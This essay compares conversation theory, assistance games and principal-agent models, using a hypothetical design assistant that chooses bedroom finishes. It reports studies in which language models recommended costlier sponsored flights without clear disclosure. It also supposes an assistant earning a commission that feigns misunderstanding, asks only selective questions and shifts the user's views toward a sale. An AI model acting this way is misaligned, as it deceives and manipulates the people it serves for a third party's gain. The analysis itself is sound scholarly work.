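# Shared meaning and conflicting objectives: conversation theory, assistance games and principal-agent models

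## Misunderstanding and conflict of interest as separate failures

A mutual-adaptation model describes two systems that each change in response to the other. A person who works with a software assistant learns which phrasings get results, and the assistant, if it keeps a record, builds an estimate of what that person likes. Each is then responding to a partner that its own actions have changed. A door that opens when someone steps on a mat doesn't fit the definition, because it responds the same way every time. In *What is conversation?*, an essay on interaction design, Dubberly and Pangaro use the term "learning system" for a participant that changes internally through experience, as both participants do in a mutual-adaptation model.

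The idea comes from cybernetics, which the mathematician Norbert Wiener defined as the study of communication and control in animals and machines. Its standard example is the thermostat. The switch turns the heater on and off, but the heater's warmth also works the switch, so *Second Order Cybernetics* (Glanville, 2024) points out that "controller" and "controlled" are roles assigned by an observer. Second-order cybernetics, which developed between 1968 and 1975, extends this circular view to the observer by studying systems that include the person describing them. In *Cybernetics of Cybernetics* (1979), the physicist Heinz von Foerster called it the cybernetics of observing systems, as opposed to observed ones. He credited the British cybernetician Gordon Pask with a parallel distinction between an observer who enters a system by stipulating the system's purpose and one who enters by stipulating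 his own. Von Foerster's later lecture, *Ethics and Second-Order Cybernetics* (1991), contrasts an independent observer who watches the world go by with a participant who acts on the world and is affected by it. A person who uses an assistant is a participant in this sense, so a description of the system should include her purposes as well as the machine's.

AI researchers have recently returned to the theme. Shen and Pataranutaporn (2025), in *Human-AI Interaction Alignment*, argue for "bidirectional" alignment, in which people and AI adapt to each other, whereas most earlier work adapted only the AI. The evidence so far is thin. Moghaddam and Alipour (2026), in *Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration*, reviewed 50 works and found mutual adaptation in seven, one-way adaptation in 20 and none in 23. Only 11 of the 50 looked beyond a single episode. *Co-Alignment* (2025) reports a 46% gain in synergy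 when both sides adapt, but the test used surrogates in place of people.

Moghaddam and Alipour also cite a meta-analysis of 106 experiments in which people and AI together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. A pair can do badly for many reasons, including lack of skill. Two of these concern the relation between the partners, who may have misunderstood each other or had different objectives.

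### Agreement on meaning and agreement on objectives

Two parties can agree on meaning without agreeing on objectives, and vice versa. They agree on meaning when they share a code, a convention linking words or acts to what they stand for. They agree on objectives when they are trying to bring about the same outcome.

Two friends agree to meet "at the station entrance", but the station has two entrances and each friend waits at a different one. Both want to meet, and either would have walked to the other entrance had they known. In an example from Dubberly and Pangaro, two people want to eat together, but one prefers Italian food and the other does not want to spend much or listen to opera. They understand each other but want different things, so more explanation will not settle where they eat, although bargaining might.

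In *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions*, Jones, Lombardi and colleagues (2026) reproduced misunderstanding between partners with no conflict of interest under controlled conditions. One partner described one of ten tangrams, ambiguous figures made from geometric shapes, and the other tried to pick it out. They swapped roles every turn for 50 rounds and learned after each round whether the pick was right. Neither had anything to gain from a wrong pick. Pairs of people went from 81% correct in the first ten rounds to 93% in the last ten. Pairs of copies of GPT-5, a large language model from OpenAI, went from 56% to 99%. Mixed pairs of a person and GPT-5 began at 54% and reached only about 70%.

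People and the model could each build a working code with their own kind, but the two codes did not match. People mostly used analogies, such as "the ice skater", while the model tended to describe geometry. A second experiment suggests that the mismatch was not due to a hidden difference in objectives, which might exist because writing takes a person effort and a model has no built-in reason to be brief. When Jones and colleagues instructed the model to use short analogies, the messages in its games with people became as short as those between people. Accuracy improved somewhat but stayed well below that of human pairs.

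Sponsored recommendations are the reverse case. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, studied what language models do when the interests of the user and the company deploying the model differ. Most of the 23 models they tested recommended a sponsored flight that cost about twice as much as the alternative. Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask for a Table*, repeated the tests on twelve models. Each model's instructions made it the booking assistant for a travel site with three airline sponsors. A user asked for help getting to Mumbai, and the model could offer a sponsored flight for $1,200–1,500 or an unsponsored one on a comparable schedule for $500–700. Ten open-weight models recommended the more expensive flight in 46.9% of trials.

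That result alone does not rule out misunderstanding, because the user never said that price mattered. Another test comes closer to ruling it out. The user ended the request by naming the cheaper, non-sponsored airline as the one to book, and could hardly have been clearer. The ten models still brought up the sponsored flight in 42% of trials, and in 72% of those cases they failed to disclose the sponsorship clearly.

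Ryan Liu, one of the researchers behind the original study, told Yashee in *As chatbots serve ads* that such a conflict arises when the company and the user want different things from the chatbot. On this account, the rival objective belongs to the company. A human salesperson on commission would still want the commission after drawing up a neutral comparison table, but the model receives no money, and the sponsor's interest reaches it only as a line in its instructions. This may explain why the ten models' rate of sponsored recommendations fell to 1.0% when the user first asked for such a table.

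### Payoffs, beliefs and equilibrium

Game theory provides the standard way to write down objectives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* (2006) defines it as the study of how rational players' interactions produce outcomes with respect to their preferences, including outcomes no player intended.

*Game Theory* (Turocy and von Stengel, 2003) describes a payoff as a number that measures how desirable an outcome is to a player, "for whatever reason". Payoffs therefore need not be selfish or monetary, and can include a friend's comfort if the player cares about it. When the outcome is uncertain, the expected payoff is the sum of the possible payoffs, each multiplied by its probability. If all players receive the same payoff, called a common payoff, they want the same outcomes even though they may know different things.

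Private information is whatever one player knows and another does not. Game theorists represent it as the player's type, which comes from a list of possibilities fixed before play. A belief is the set of probabilities that the other player assigns to the types on that list. Bayesian updating is the rule for revising a belief after an observation: multiply the old probability of each type by the probability that this type would have produced the observation, then rescale so that the results sum to one. For a type t and a message m,

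P(t | m) = P(m | t) P(t) / Σ P(m | t′) P(t′),

where the sum runs over every type t′ on the list.

A Nash equilibrium, or equilibrium for short, is a list of strategies, one per player, from which no player can gain by switching alone. It need not be good for anyone. Turocy and von Stengel give the example of an internet provider that chooses between high and low quality while a customer decides whether to buy. The contract cannot specify quality in a way that a third party could verify. If the customer buys and quality is high, each gets 2. If she buys and quality is low, the provider gets 3 and she gets 0. If she does not buy, she gets 1, and the provider gets 1 from low quality and 0 from high. Low quality gives the provider a higher payoff whether or not she buys. She foresees this and does not buy, so each gets 1 instead of the 2 they would get if she bought and quality were high.

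Nobody in this story has misunderstood anything, because game theory often assumes that the structure of a game is common knowledge, meaning that every player knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on. The provider and customer therefore agree from the outset on what counts as high quality. A modeller who wants them to disagree about this has to add the disagreement to the model explicitly.

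### The bedroom example

A small example can illustrate both failures. A homeowner asks a design assistant, which may be software, for a "quiet" bedroom. She means acoustically quiet with probability 0.6 and visually plain with probability 0.4. She knows which she means, but the assistant knows only the probabilities. It can install acoustic panels or a plain finish, but not both. The result is worth 1 to her if it matches what she meant and 0 if it doesn't.

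| The assistant installs | She means acoustically quiet (probability 0.6) | She means visually plain (probability 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| Acoustic panels | 1 | 0 |
| Plain finish | 0 | 1 |

The word "quiet" alone doesn't help the assistant work out which column applies. She would say it in either case, so P(m | t) equals 1 for both types, and by Bayes' rule the assistant's probabilities stay at 0.6 and 0.4. A remark that one type makes more often than the other would change them, though the basic example includes none. Suppose she also complained about traffic, and people who want silence make this complaint three times as often as people who want plain walls. The odds would then move from 3:2 to 9:2, which puts the probability of "acoustically quiet" at about 0.82.

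She can instead talk the matter through with the assistant, at a cost to her of 0.1. This cost represents what Dubberly and Pangaro call "bio-cost", the energy, time, attention and stress that a conversation demands. Like the other numbers, 0.1 is stipulated. The set-up specifies the cost of talking but not how much the talk settles, because that depends on the theory applied.

In some versions, the assistant or the firm that runs it earns a commission on panels, regardless of what the homeowner meant. In the others, it has nothing to gain from a mismatch. Shopping software already includes such commissions. Shopify's *Earn with promoted placements*, a programme still in limited preview, pays developers 0.3% of the purchases they refer, and a higher rate on some products where the merchant funds it. Its terms require developers to tell buyers that they may earn a commission. Disclosure gives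 the buyer a more accurate belief about the seller's payoff but doesn't change the payoff itself.

We can describe the assistant's uncertainty in this example as not knowing what the homeowner means by "quiet" or as not knowing what she wants, and the same 0.6 applies either way. The first description treats the problem as a gap in a shared code, while the second treats it as private information about an objective. The difference seems to matter little when there are only two rooms to choose from. It matters more if the homeowner has in mind a kind of quiet that is not among the possibilities the assistant considers.

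Now suppose that she wanted a plain room and comes home to acoustic panels. She cannot tell from the panels whether the assistant misread the word or followed the commission. She needs to know, because a clearer conversation would fix a misreading, while paying the assistant differently would remove the commission's influence. The causes can also combine. An assistant that earns a commission might ask what colour of panel she prefers and never ask whether she meant sound or looks. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) describes this pattern for shopping assistants. The platform asks about an attribute on which the sponsored product excels, the user answers truthfully, and a recommender that follows her answers faithfully still picks something worse for her. The paper's test was synthetic, so it shows that the pattern can arise but not how common it is.

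Each of the available theories covers part of this problem. Pask's conversation theory deals with the code. It describes how two participants come to share a concept and can show that they share it, but it has no term for payoffs. Assistance games give human and machine a common payoff that only the human knows at the start. Principal-agent models and mechanism design cover contracts and rules for players whose payoffs diverge. These formal models state objectives exactly but take most of the meaning of words and acts as given. What does each framework leave out of the homeowner's story? Can a single model represent both what she means by "quiet" and what the assistant stands to earn from the panels?

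## How conversation theory models agreement, and where goals enter it

In the mid-1950s, Gordon Pask built Musicolour, a conversational machine that turned the sound of a piano into a light show. Pangaro, in *Questions for conversation theory or conversation theory in one hour*, describes how the lights at first followed the pianist's pitch range. If she stayed in that range for more than ten or fifteen seconds, the lights responded less, and she had to change her playing to bring them back. Over the next two decades, Pask and his colleagues at System Research, his company in Richmond, Surrey, built a series of teaching machines around similar feedback loops, and conversation theory grew out of that work.

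The standard case in conversation theory is a lesson in which a learner and a human or machine teacher discuss a topic while an observer records what they say and build. In *Conversation Theory*, Pask (1976) argued that watching a person respond to stimuli reveals little about conscious thought, and that a suitable dialogue reveals far more. He therefore needed definitions of a concept, a memory and a participant that an observer could apply to a recorded exchange.

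### Concepts, memories and participants

For Pask, a concept is a procedure that brings something about, rather than a category or a mental picture, as people usually think of it. Someone who has the concept of a circle can produce one in her head, on paper or with a tool. Manning (2021), in *What is conversation theory?*, quotes Pask's description of a concept as "a procedure for doing something, not a class", and compares it to a loop that tests whether a condition holds, acts if it doesn't, tests again and stops when it does. A person drawing a circle freehand runs such a loop when she notices the line drifting towards the centre and corrects it.

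A memory is also a procedure, and it produces the concept. Someone who forgets how to draw a circle may still remember that every point on it is the same distance from the centre, and can work out a method again from that. Pask took the idea from the theory of self-reproducing automata, which are abstract machines that build copies of themselves. He calls a concept stable if the person's memory can keep rebuilding it.

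An observer can see the results of these procedures in a conversation. When a learner carries out a concept, the observer sees an example, such as a drawn circle. When she sets out the steps, the observer gets an explanation, which may be a working model instead of words. When she runs the memory, the observer gets a derivation, an account of how this topic follows from others. Pask credited a learner with understanding a topic only if she gave both an explanation and a derivation. Manning describes explanation and derivation as levels of conversation, one about how to do something and the other about why doing it that way works.

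Pask also distinguished participants from the bodies they occupy. An "M-individual", or mechanical individual, is a brain or machine that an observer can pick out in space. A "P-individual", or psychological individual, is a self-sustaining, coherent set of concepts and memories, whatever brain or machine it runs on. A woman arguing with herself about a job offer is one M-individual but may contain two P-individuals. A close-knit team may form a single P-individual spread over several brains. The conversation is itself a P-individual. Pask liked this definition partly because it removes questions such as which of two people owns an idea they worked out together.

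### The circle, made two ways

Pask recorded what a participant can derive from what in an entailment mesh, a network of topics joined by derivations. His standard illustration is the circle. One participant, A, makes a circle by using a compass on a plane. If T stands for the circle, P for the compass and Q for the plane, A's mesh contains three derivations:

P, Q → T  
T, Q → P  
T, P → Q

The circle, the compass and the plane must each be derivable from the other two. From the circle and the plane, A can work out that a compass must hold one point at a fixed distance from another. From the circle and the compass, she can work out that the moving point travels over a flat surface. If all she could do was derive the circle from the compass and the plane, she would be following a recipe, and she could not work out a part she had forgotten.

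This requirement set Pask apart from some of his contemporaries. Steltzer and Kingsley's method for mapping a school subject prohibited loops, much as a mathematical proof may not assume its own conclusion. Pask agreed that the prohibition was convenient for computation but rejected it on psychological grounds. He used their method for small parts of a course and then restored the loops.

The other participant, B, makes a circle by slicing a cylinder. His mesh has the same shape as A's but different contents, with the cylinder (R) and the slice (S) in place of the compass and the plane. Both say "circle" and would accept each other's use of the word, but what Pask called an agreement over an understanding requires more. A explains how she makes a circle and why it works. B rebuilds her procedure out of concepts he already has and carries it out, and A checks the result against what she meant.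 Then they swap roles. At the end each can produce the circle by either method, and each has confirmed that the other can. Pask wrote the shared topic as T*, and Pangaro explains that the asterisk marks the overlap between the two concepts. A's concept still includes experiences that B doesn't have.

In teachback, the listener rebuilds the concept for the speaker to check. This can reveal errors that would stay hidden if the listener only said she understood. Suppose B tells A that cutting a cylinder produces a circle. A says she understands, but in her teachback she cuts at a slant and gets an ellipse. Without the teachback, they might have kept agreeing about "cutting a cylinder" without noticing that B meant a cut at right angles to the axis. Pask wanted learners to build working models wherever they could because how a model behaves depends on how it is built, whatever the learner believes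 about it.

Once A and B have agreed, an expert mapping the subject can record the correspondence between their methods in the mesh as an analogy. Pask called such analogies petrified agreements. A later student who comes to understand why the compass and the cylinder give the same figure in some sense repeats the agreement that A and B reached.

Pask distinguished accepting the same statements from attaching matching models to them. Exact matches are rare, and he thought that two people usually have to change both the statements and the models before the models correspond. For example, the homeowner and her design assistant both accept the statement "the bedroom should be quiet". If she pictures plain walls and the assistant plans to install acoustic panels, they agree on the sentence but not on what follows from it. In a teachback, the assistant would describe the panels or show her a rendering,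 and she would see the mistake before anyone ordered materials.

She might also find that neither option is right. Perhaps a quiet bedroom, for her, is one with no trace of work in it, and she needs someone to take out the desk. Dubberly and Pangaro contrast conversation with Claude Shannon's model of communication, in which the receiver picks out one message from a set that both sides already know. In a conversation, A and B can end up with a concept that neither had at the start, and so can the homeowner and the assistant.

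In the simpler case, she means one of the two things and the conversation settles which. Without the conversation, the assistant would install panels, and she could expect 0.6. After a successful conversation, it installs what she meant, and she gets 0.9, which is 1 minus 0.1 for having the conversation. Conversation theory explains how talking could produce that gain of 0.3, but the theory itself doesn't include these numbers.

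### Matched and mismatched teaching

Pask tested these ideas on students. He had noticed that people who were free to choose their own route through a subject tended to be either serialists, who worked on one topic at a time, or holists, who worked on several at once. If a lesson is a conversation, teaching that follows the wrong route for a student should make it hard for them to build the concept at all, even when every statement in the lesson is clear.

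In one experiment, 16 students first explored an invented taxonomy of "Clobbits" as they pleased, and the researchers classified each student as a serialist or a holist. The students then learned a similarly structured taxonomy, the "Gandlemullers", from a programmed text, a printed course that presents its material in a set order. Half received a text written for their own style, and half received one written for the other style. All eight matched students scored between 28 and 30 out of 30. At least seven of the eight mismatched students scored 21 or less, and the four serialists given the holist text scored between 7 and 9.

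A study with different students added a conversational condition using CASTE (Course Assembly System and Tutorial Environment), a machine that displayed a map of the topics in a course. Each student picked a topic to aim for, chose a route to it and built working models along the way.

| Condition | Students | Mean test score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mismatched teaching | 8 | 31.5% | 6.1 |
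| Matched teaching | 8 | 61.0% | 4.8 |
| Conversation through CASTE | 10 | 96.0% | 5.6 |

The differences are too large to attribute to chance, even with groups this small. Their cause is less clear for CASTE, which counted a topic as learned only when the student had explained and derived it. Its users had in effect already passed a demanding test on everything they covered, and this extra practice could account for part of the gap.

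A comparison within the Clobbits experiment isolates teachback better. After the first session, some students taught the material back, while others did a plausible imitation of teachback in which they answered questions but never had to explain anything. One student who taught the material back went from 13 to 30 between the two sessions, and one who did the imitation fell from 25 to 17. The difference between the groups was significant at the 1% level. In a later study of 62 polytechnic students, those who had received mismatched teaching also left more false statements uncorrected when they taught a subject back.

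Pask's group designed and ran all of these experiments, using taxonomies and a few textbook topics. Still, the results support the central idea about meaning, that people who have to rebuild a concept retain it better than people who only give right answers about it. The results don't show what happens when one party would prefer the other to misunderstand, because nobody in the experiments had that preference.

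### Where goals enter

Every student in these studies had agreed to learn. Pask called this agreement a contract and made it a condition of the kind of conversation he studied. The learner must have a "need to cooperate", and the teacher must be able to supply the cooperation. They settle the contract in ordinary language before the recorded exchange begins. The theory therefore requires participants to want to learn, and this wish stays fixed while concepts change.

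Goals are part of conversation theory. Pangaro writes that a conversation begins with a participant who has a goal, possibly an unformed one, and that people may come to agree on intent and values, among other things. The distinction between how and why also involves goals. In an example that Manning takes from Pangaro, "I am thirsty" belongs to the level of why, since it gives the point of doing something, and "I can get a glass of water" belongs to the level of how. Similarly, the homeowner could say that she wants quiet because she sleeps badly, and the assistant could teach that reason back to her.

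In a chapter on conversations with many aim topics, Pask's 1976 book describes a system for two learners, each with a separate map of the same subject and a separate aim marked on it. The system asked each learner what he thought of a topic, what he thought his partner thought of it, and what he thought his partner thought he thought. The learners could work together if their views matched or, failing that, if each knew what the other thought. Pask also recommended that at least one of them be confident and correct about the topic, scoring around 0.8 on a scale that rewarded well-placed confidence.

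In pilot trials, some pairs settled into stable groups. Partners with the same learning style seemed more likely to do so, but a few mixed pairs did too, by dividing the work. The serialist and the holist in such a pair kept different aims and routes, and each knew why the other learned as he did. Game theory also includes such beliefs about beliefs, so the two approaches overlap here.

The word "aim" is misleading, though, because Pask introduced it as a stand-in for a participant's focus of attention. Two learners with different aims are looking at different parts of a subject, and neither loses anything when the other achieves their aim.

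Dubberly and Pangaro come closer to a conflict of interest. In their model of coordination, one participant asks another to do something for payment. The second does it, and the first pays after confirming that her goal has been achieved. They note on the diagram that receiving compensation is one of the second participant's goals, so the two people want different things and trade. Another diagram shows collaboration, in which the participants agree on a goal and then an action, carry it out and ask whether it worked. If it didn't, they revise the action or the goal.

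These diagrams work as guides for people dealing honestly with each other. In the payment model, the outcome depends on whether the second participant has completed the agreed action, but the model has no branch for the case where he says he has and the first participant says he hasn't. He might gain by claiming payment for half-finished work, and the first participant might gain by finding fault with a job done well. Predicting whether either would do so requires knowing what each stands to gain and what the other can check, which the diagrams don't show.

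In a seminar, Pangaro (2018) applies conversational models to the settlement that South Korea and Japan reached, 70 years after the Second World War, over the "comfort women" whom the Japanese military had forced into sexual slavery. The slides list a one-time payment of $8.3 million, the removal of a memorial statue and a promise that the resolution would be final. Pangaro comments that everyone has their own priorities, and asks where the women themselves are in this picture. A model of conversation leaves that question open, because two governments can understand each other very well and still settle a matter at the expense of people who took no part in the talks.

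In *The Limits of Togetherness* (1980), Pask presented conversation as a way to resolve conflict, by which he meant conflict between incompatible procedures. For example, if participant A's method needs a flat surface and participant B's needs a solid, neither can carry out the other's method where they are working. They can resolve this by keeping the flat surface and the solid apart and then agreeing on how the two methods correspond. Pask also counted agreeing to differ as a form of agreement. The paper also warns that closely linked systems may make people think alike.

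That treatment does not resolve a conflict of interest. The firm that runs the design assistant can already distinguish panels from a plain finish, since its commission depends on the difference. The concepts are compatible, and further explanation will not increase the commission on a plain finish.

### From competence to willingness

The gap matters most for teachback, because a user who hears her wishes explained back correctly is likely to feel safe. An argument with three premises shows why she may not be safe.

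1. An assistant that passes teachback has shown that it can explain, derive and model what the user wants.
2. An agent that can carry out a procedure need not carry it out.
3. If the assistant, or the firm that runs it, gains more from some other action, it has a reason to take that action.

It follows that an assistant can pass teachback and still act against the user.

The argument assumes that Pask's teachback test is strict and that the assistant understands the user completely. A superficial system might pass a weak test by repeating the user's words, but the argument doesn't depend on any flaw in the method.

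Pask's definitions support the claim that ability doesn't imply action. He wrote that a concept may be "selectively executed" so long as memory keeps it stable. A person's repertoire contains many procedures that she isn't running and some that she will never run. For example, a locksmith may be able to teach back every step of a burglary without ever committing one. Teachback also takes place during the conversation, while the assistant is explaining or building a model, but the user cares about what it later does with her money and her walls.

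Conversation theory has no payoffs to represent a participant's reason to act otherwise. Without them, one cannot say when a participant would gain by feigning agreement or confusion. An assistant that earns a commission on panels might fail a teachback on purpose, apologise for having misunderstood "quiet", and install the panels anyway. Pask's observer would record this as a misconception and prescribe more conversation.

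In the bedroom example, suppose the commission is large enough that the assistant will install panels whatever it learns. The homeowner talks with it until they fully agree on what she means, so the conversation succeeds by every standard Pask set. She gets panels, which she wanted with probability 0.6, and the effort of talking reduces her expected result by 0.1, to 0.5. She would have done better without the conversation, with an expected result of 0.6, because the assistant would have installed the same panels.

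A defender of the theory could reply that this kind of understanding is shallow. If participants can agree on intent and values, as Pangaro says, then an assistant that truly shared the homeowner's concept of a good bedroom would share her wish for one. This reply has some force when the participants are friends, or a teacher and a pupil who like each other. But a participant can reproduce a wish as a concept without having the wish. A skilled negotiator, for example, works out accurately what the other side wants in order to concede as little of it as possible.

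Pask's framework contains a more interesting version of the reply. He allowed that A's hypotheses about B may become rich enough to sustain themselves, and that they then form a new P-individual that runs on A's brain. An assistant that understood the homeowner this well would contain something like her point of view. But the firm's instruction to favour panels would run on the same machine, and the theory doesn't settle which of the two controls the order form. Separating participants from bodies was convenient for describing shared ideas, but it is awkward here because commissions go to companies, not P-individuals.

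### Trust and the right to leave

Cyberneticians have an answer that relies on real conversations continuing over time, rather than on both sides wanting the same things. Dubberly and Pangaro argue that lasting commerce needs trust, which people build through ongoing relationships, and that these relationships depend on agreeing about goals and actions through conversation. Either side may also leave at any time, for any reason, so each must find the exchange worthwhile, and a firm that cheated its customers would lose them.

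This is a serious reply, and teachback makes it stronger than its proponents have noticed. If the assistant had correctly taught back that the homeowner wanted plain walls, and she then came home to panels, she could rule out a misunderstanding. Teachback would not guarantee that the assistant acted well, but it would remove the best excuse for acting badly. A record of it would also give her grounds for complaint and give other customers a reason to go elsewhere.

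The reply holds only if three things are true. First, the homeowner has to be able to see that something went wrong, which is hard when an assistant that always installs panels gives the right result in six homes out of ten. Second, the firm has to expect enough future business from her, or from people she talks to, to outweigh the commission. That is plausible for an assistant that orders groceries every week, but much less so for one that fits out a bedroom once in fifteen years. Third, she has to have a better alternative. If every design assistant on the market earns a commission on panels, switching between them achieves little, and leaving all of them means giving up the help. The customer in Turocy and von Stengel's quality game protected herself in that last way, which left both sides worse off.

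Trust is also vulnerable because participants in a conversation change each other's concepts. Pask conceded that the teacher, whether a person or a machine, biases the exchange, though he thought that in a system like CASTE one could estimate the bias afterwards. A commission would bias the assistant towards a sale. Over a long and friendly conversation, it might bring the homeowner round to a notion of quiet that requires panels. She would then sincerely pass teachback on that notion and have no complaint. Pask did not model strategic messages, so his theory does not address how far she should believe an adviser who has a stake in her decision.

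### Disagreeing with a machine

Pask once remarked that one cannot disagree with a machine, only call it broken. For example, a calculator that gives 5 as the sum of 2 and 2 is faulty; it doesn't have a different view of arithmetic. The remark is hard to reconcile with his more ambitious plans, in which a computer would be a design partner with its own concepts. Pangaro describes Pask's diagram of such a partnership as broadly symmetrical between designer and machine. The remark also fits the commission case badly. When a design assistant installs panels because the firm told it to, the homeowner has good reason to object, even though the machine is working as its operator intended. Her disagreement is with the firm, which took no part in the conversation.

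Language models let researchers try out parts of the theory with machines that can talk. In *Conversation Theory for Design Agents*, Battle (2023) gave GPT-3.5, a model far weaker than today's, three facts about the layout of a knife, a spoon, a glass and a dish, then asked where the knife was in relation to the dish. He collected twenty answers under each of six settings, and most were wrong by a wide margin. He then added a critic, a simple program that extracted statements about position from the dialogue, used them to map the table, and reported any contradictions or omissions. With the critic, the model answered correctly by its second turn in every trial.

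Battle treats the model and the critic as two of Pask's P-individuals, which together perform better than either alone, and proposes this arrangement as an approach to AI alignment. The evidence is weaker than that description suggests. In his printed dialogues, the critic states that the knife is on the left of the dish, and the model then repeats it. Pask would not have accepted this as teachback, which requires the model to explain how the answer follows from the spoon and the glass, or to place a new object without help. It looks more like the imitation version, which helped Pask's students very little.

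The critic's task was also easy in that no one cared where the knife was. A similar program could compare a design assistant's order with the plan the homeowner had approved, and flag any panels ordered in place of plain walls. That would be useful to her if she chose the critic herself, but if it came from the firm that earned the commission, she would need a reason to trust the critic as well as the assistant.

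An essay by Eryk Salvaggio on the wiki of LJUDMILA, a digital arts association in Ljubljana, applies Pask's ideas to language models at a larger scale. Pask thought that a system looks like a black box when an experimenter assumes that a single frame of reference can hold everything relevant about it. So Salvaggio treats a language model as a web of social and technical decisions, and studies what emerges from the whole rather than its separate components. On that view, a description of the assistant should include the company that deploys it and the panel manufacturer that pays that company. To predict what the assistant will do, someone would still have to specify how much the manufacturer pays and for what.

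## Assistance games: one objective, known to only one player

In an assistance game, the machine receives exactly the same payoff as the person, so it gains nothing from panels she doesn't want. At the start, only the person knows which outcomes produce that payoff. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gave the model its standard form, and assistance games are also known by its title, or CIRL for short.

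Hadfield-Menell and colleagues started from inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program observes someone's behaviour and infers the reward (the payoff a player collects at each step) that the person is pursuing. They saw two problems with building a helper this way. First, a robot that learns from watching people in the morning that they want coffee should aim to get coffee for them, not for itself. Second, the method assumes that the person acts as efficiently as she would alone, but a learner would learn more from a slower demonstration in which she explained the steps, showed where she keeps the spare coffee and answered questions about the buttons.

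An assistance game deals with the first problem by making the person's reward the machine's objective, whatever that reward turns out to be. It deals with the second by treating the person as a player who can choose to teach the machine.

### The parts of the game

Formally, an assistance game is a list of parts,

M = ⟨S, {Aᴴ, Aᴿ}, T, {Θ, R}, P₀, γ⟩,

in which the superscripts stand for the human and the robot.

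| Part | Meaning | In the bedroom example |
|---|---|---|
| S | The possible states of the world | The room is untouched, panelled or plain |
| Aᴴ and Aᴿ | The actions open to the human and to the robot | She can make a request or answer a question; the assistant can ask, install panels or install the plain finish |
| T | The probability of each next state, given the current state and both actions | Installing panels produces a panelled room |
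| Θ | The possible values of a hidden parameter θ, which only the human observes | "Acoustically quiet" and "visually plain" |
| R | The reward that both players receive, which depends on the state, both actions and θ | 1 for a match and 0 for a mismatch, minus 0.1 if they talk |
| P₀ | The starting probabilities of states and of θ, which both players know | The room is untouched; 0.6 for "acoustically quiet" and 0.4 for "visually plain" |
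| γ | A discount factor between 0 and 1, which sets how much later rewards count | 1, because delay doesn't matter |

At the start, chance draws a state and a value of θ from P₀, and only the human observes θ. At each step, both players see the state, choose their actions, receive the reward and see what the other did. In the bedroom they take turns, which the definition allows for by leaving the waiting player nothing to do but wait. Each player follows a policy, a rule that picks an action on the basis of everything the player has observed so far. The human's policy can also depend on θ. Together, a pair of policies earns

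J(πᴴ, πᴿ) = E[ Σ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜᴴ, aₜᴿ; θ) ],

the expected sum of discounted rewards. The best pair is the one with the highest J.

Because both players share J, the human has a reason to teach and the robot has a reason to learn, although the reward doesn't include either activity. In the off-switch game, a related model, the machine's uncertainty about the objective also gives it a reason to let a person turn it off, since she may have information about the objective that it lacks.

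### From two planners to one

When players know different things and each has to plan around the other, the computing time needed to find the best pair can grow doubly exponentially with the size of the problem. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed that an assistance game is easier, because θ is its only private information.

A hypothetical coordinator advises both players but cannot see θ. He gives the human a rule that covers every possible objective, such as "prepare tomatoes if you want soup and bread if you want a sandwich", and he picks a single action for the robot. Because he wrote the human's rule, he can use Bayes' rule to infer her likely objective from her action. His problem is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the standard model of a single decision-maker who cannot see the full state of the world and acts on probabilities instead. The full state is a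 pair (s, θ), so there are only |S| × |Θ| states.

The robot therefore needs to store only the current state and its belief about θ. The design assistant could discard the whole conversation as long as it kept the probability that she meant "acoustically quiet".

The coordinator still has a great many rules to choose from, |Aᴴ| to the power |Θ|, because each rule assigns an action to every objective. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) avoids searching through them all. The human knows θ and everything the robot knows, so given the robot's plan for responding to each of her actions, one can compute which action serves her best and ignore every other rule. On a cooking task with two ingredients and three recipes, the standard method took 395 seconds and the new method took 0.11, making it about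 3,500 times faster. With four recipes, the standard method ran out of memory. The new method also works when the human chooses imperfectly, if one can state how likely she is to pick each action given its value.

The coordinator is only a mathematical device. A real homeowner doesn't meet her assistant beforehand to agree on a rule, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can program both players. Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues point out in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) that even players with a common payoff have to learn how to communicate by observing each other's actions if they have no common language.

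### Teaching, and reading acts as teaching

In the best pair of policies, the human may do something that would make no sense if she were alone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove this with an example in which the human makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple. The robot watches and then makes either 90 items of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ ranges from 0 to 1.

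Suppose θ is 0.49, so that staples are worth slightly more. On her own, the human would make two staples, worth 1.02, rather than one of each, worth 1. A robot that expects efficient behaviour would infer from the two staples that θ is below 0.5, take the average, 0.25, and make 90 staples. At her true θ, these are worth 45.9. If she makes one of each instead, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50, so she loses 0.02 on her own items and gains 4.1 on the robot's.

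The same reasoning shows when this sacrifice is worthwhile. Starting with two staples leads to a total of 92 staples, worth 92(1 − θ). Starting with one of each leads to 51 of each, worth 51. The mixed demonstration is therefore better when θ exceeds 41/92 and, by symmetry, is below 51/92, or roughly between 0.45 and 0.55. An efficient demonstrator would make one of each only if θ were exactly 0.5.

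A robot that knows she chooses this way should infer from a choice of one of each that θ is near a half. Researchers call behaviour chosen to inform "pedagogic", and an interpretation that expects it "pragmatic".

The 2016 paper also tested teaching on a larger problem. A simulated human steered a robot around a grid, and the robot then had to collect reward alone from a random starting point. In one illustration, an efficient demonstrator went straight to the area with the highest reward and stayed there, so the robot learned little beyond that area's location. A teaching demonstrator visited both high-reward areas. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared the two demonstrators on 500 randomly drawn rewards, once with three features in the landscape and once with ten. In both versions, teaching led to lower regret, which is the reward the robot lost through not knowing the true objective.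 Both demonstrators were programs, so the experiment shows that teaching would help such a robot but not that people would teach. Malik and colleagues later found encouraging signs that people do teach, in a pilot study they describe as very preliminary.

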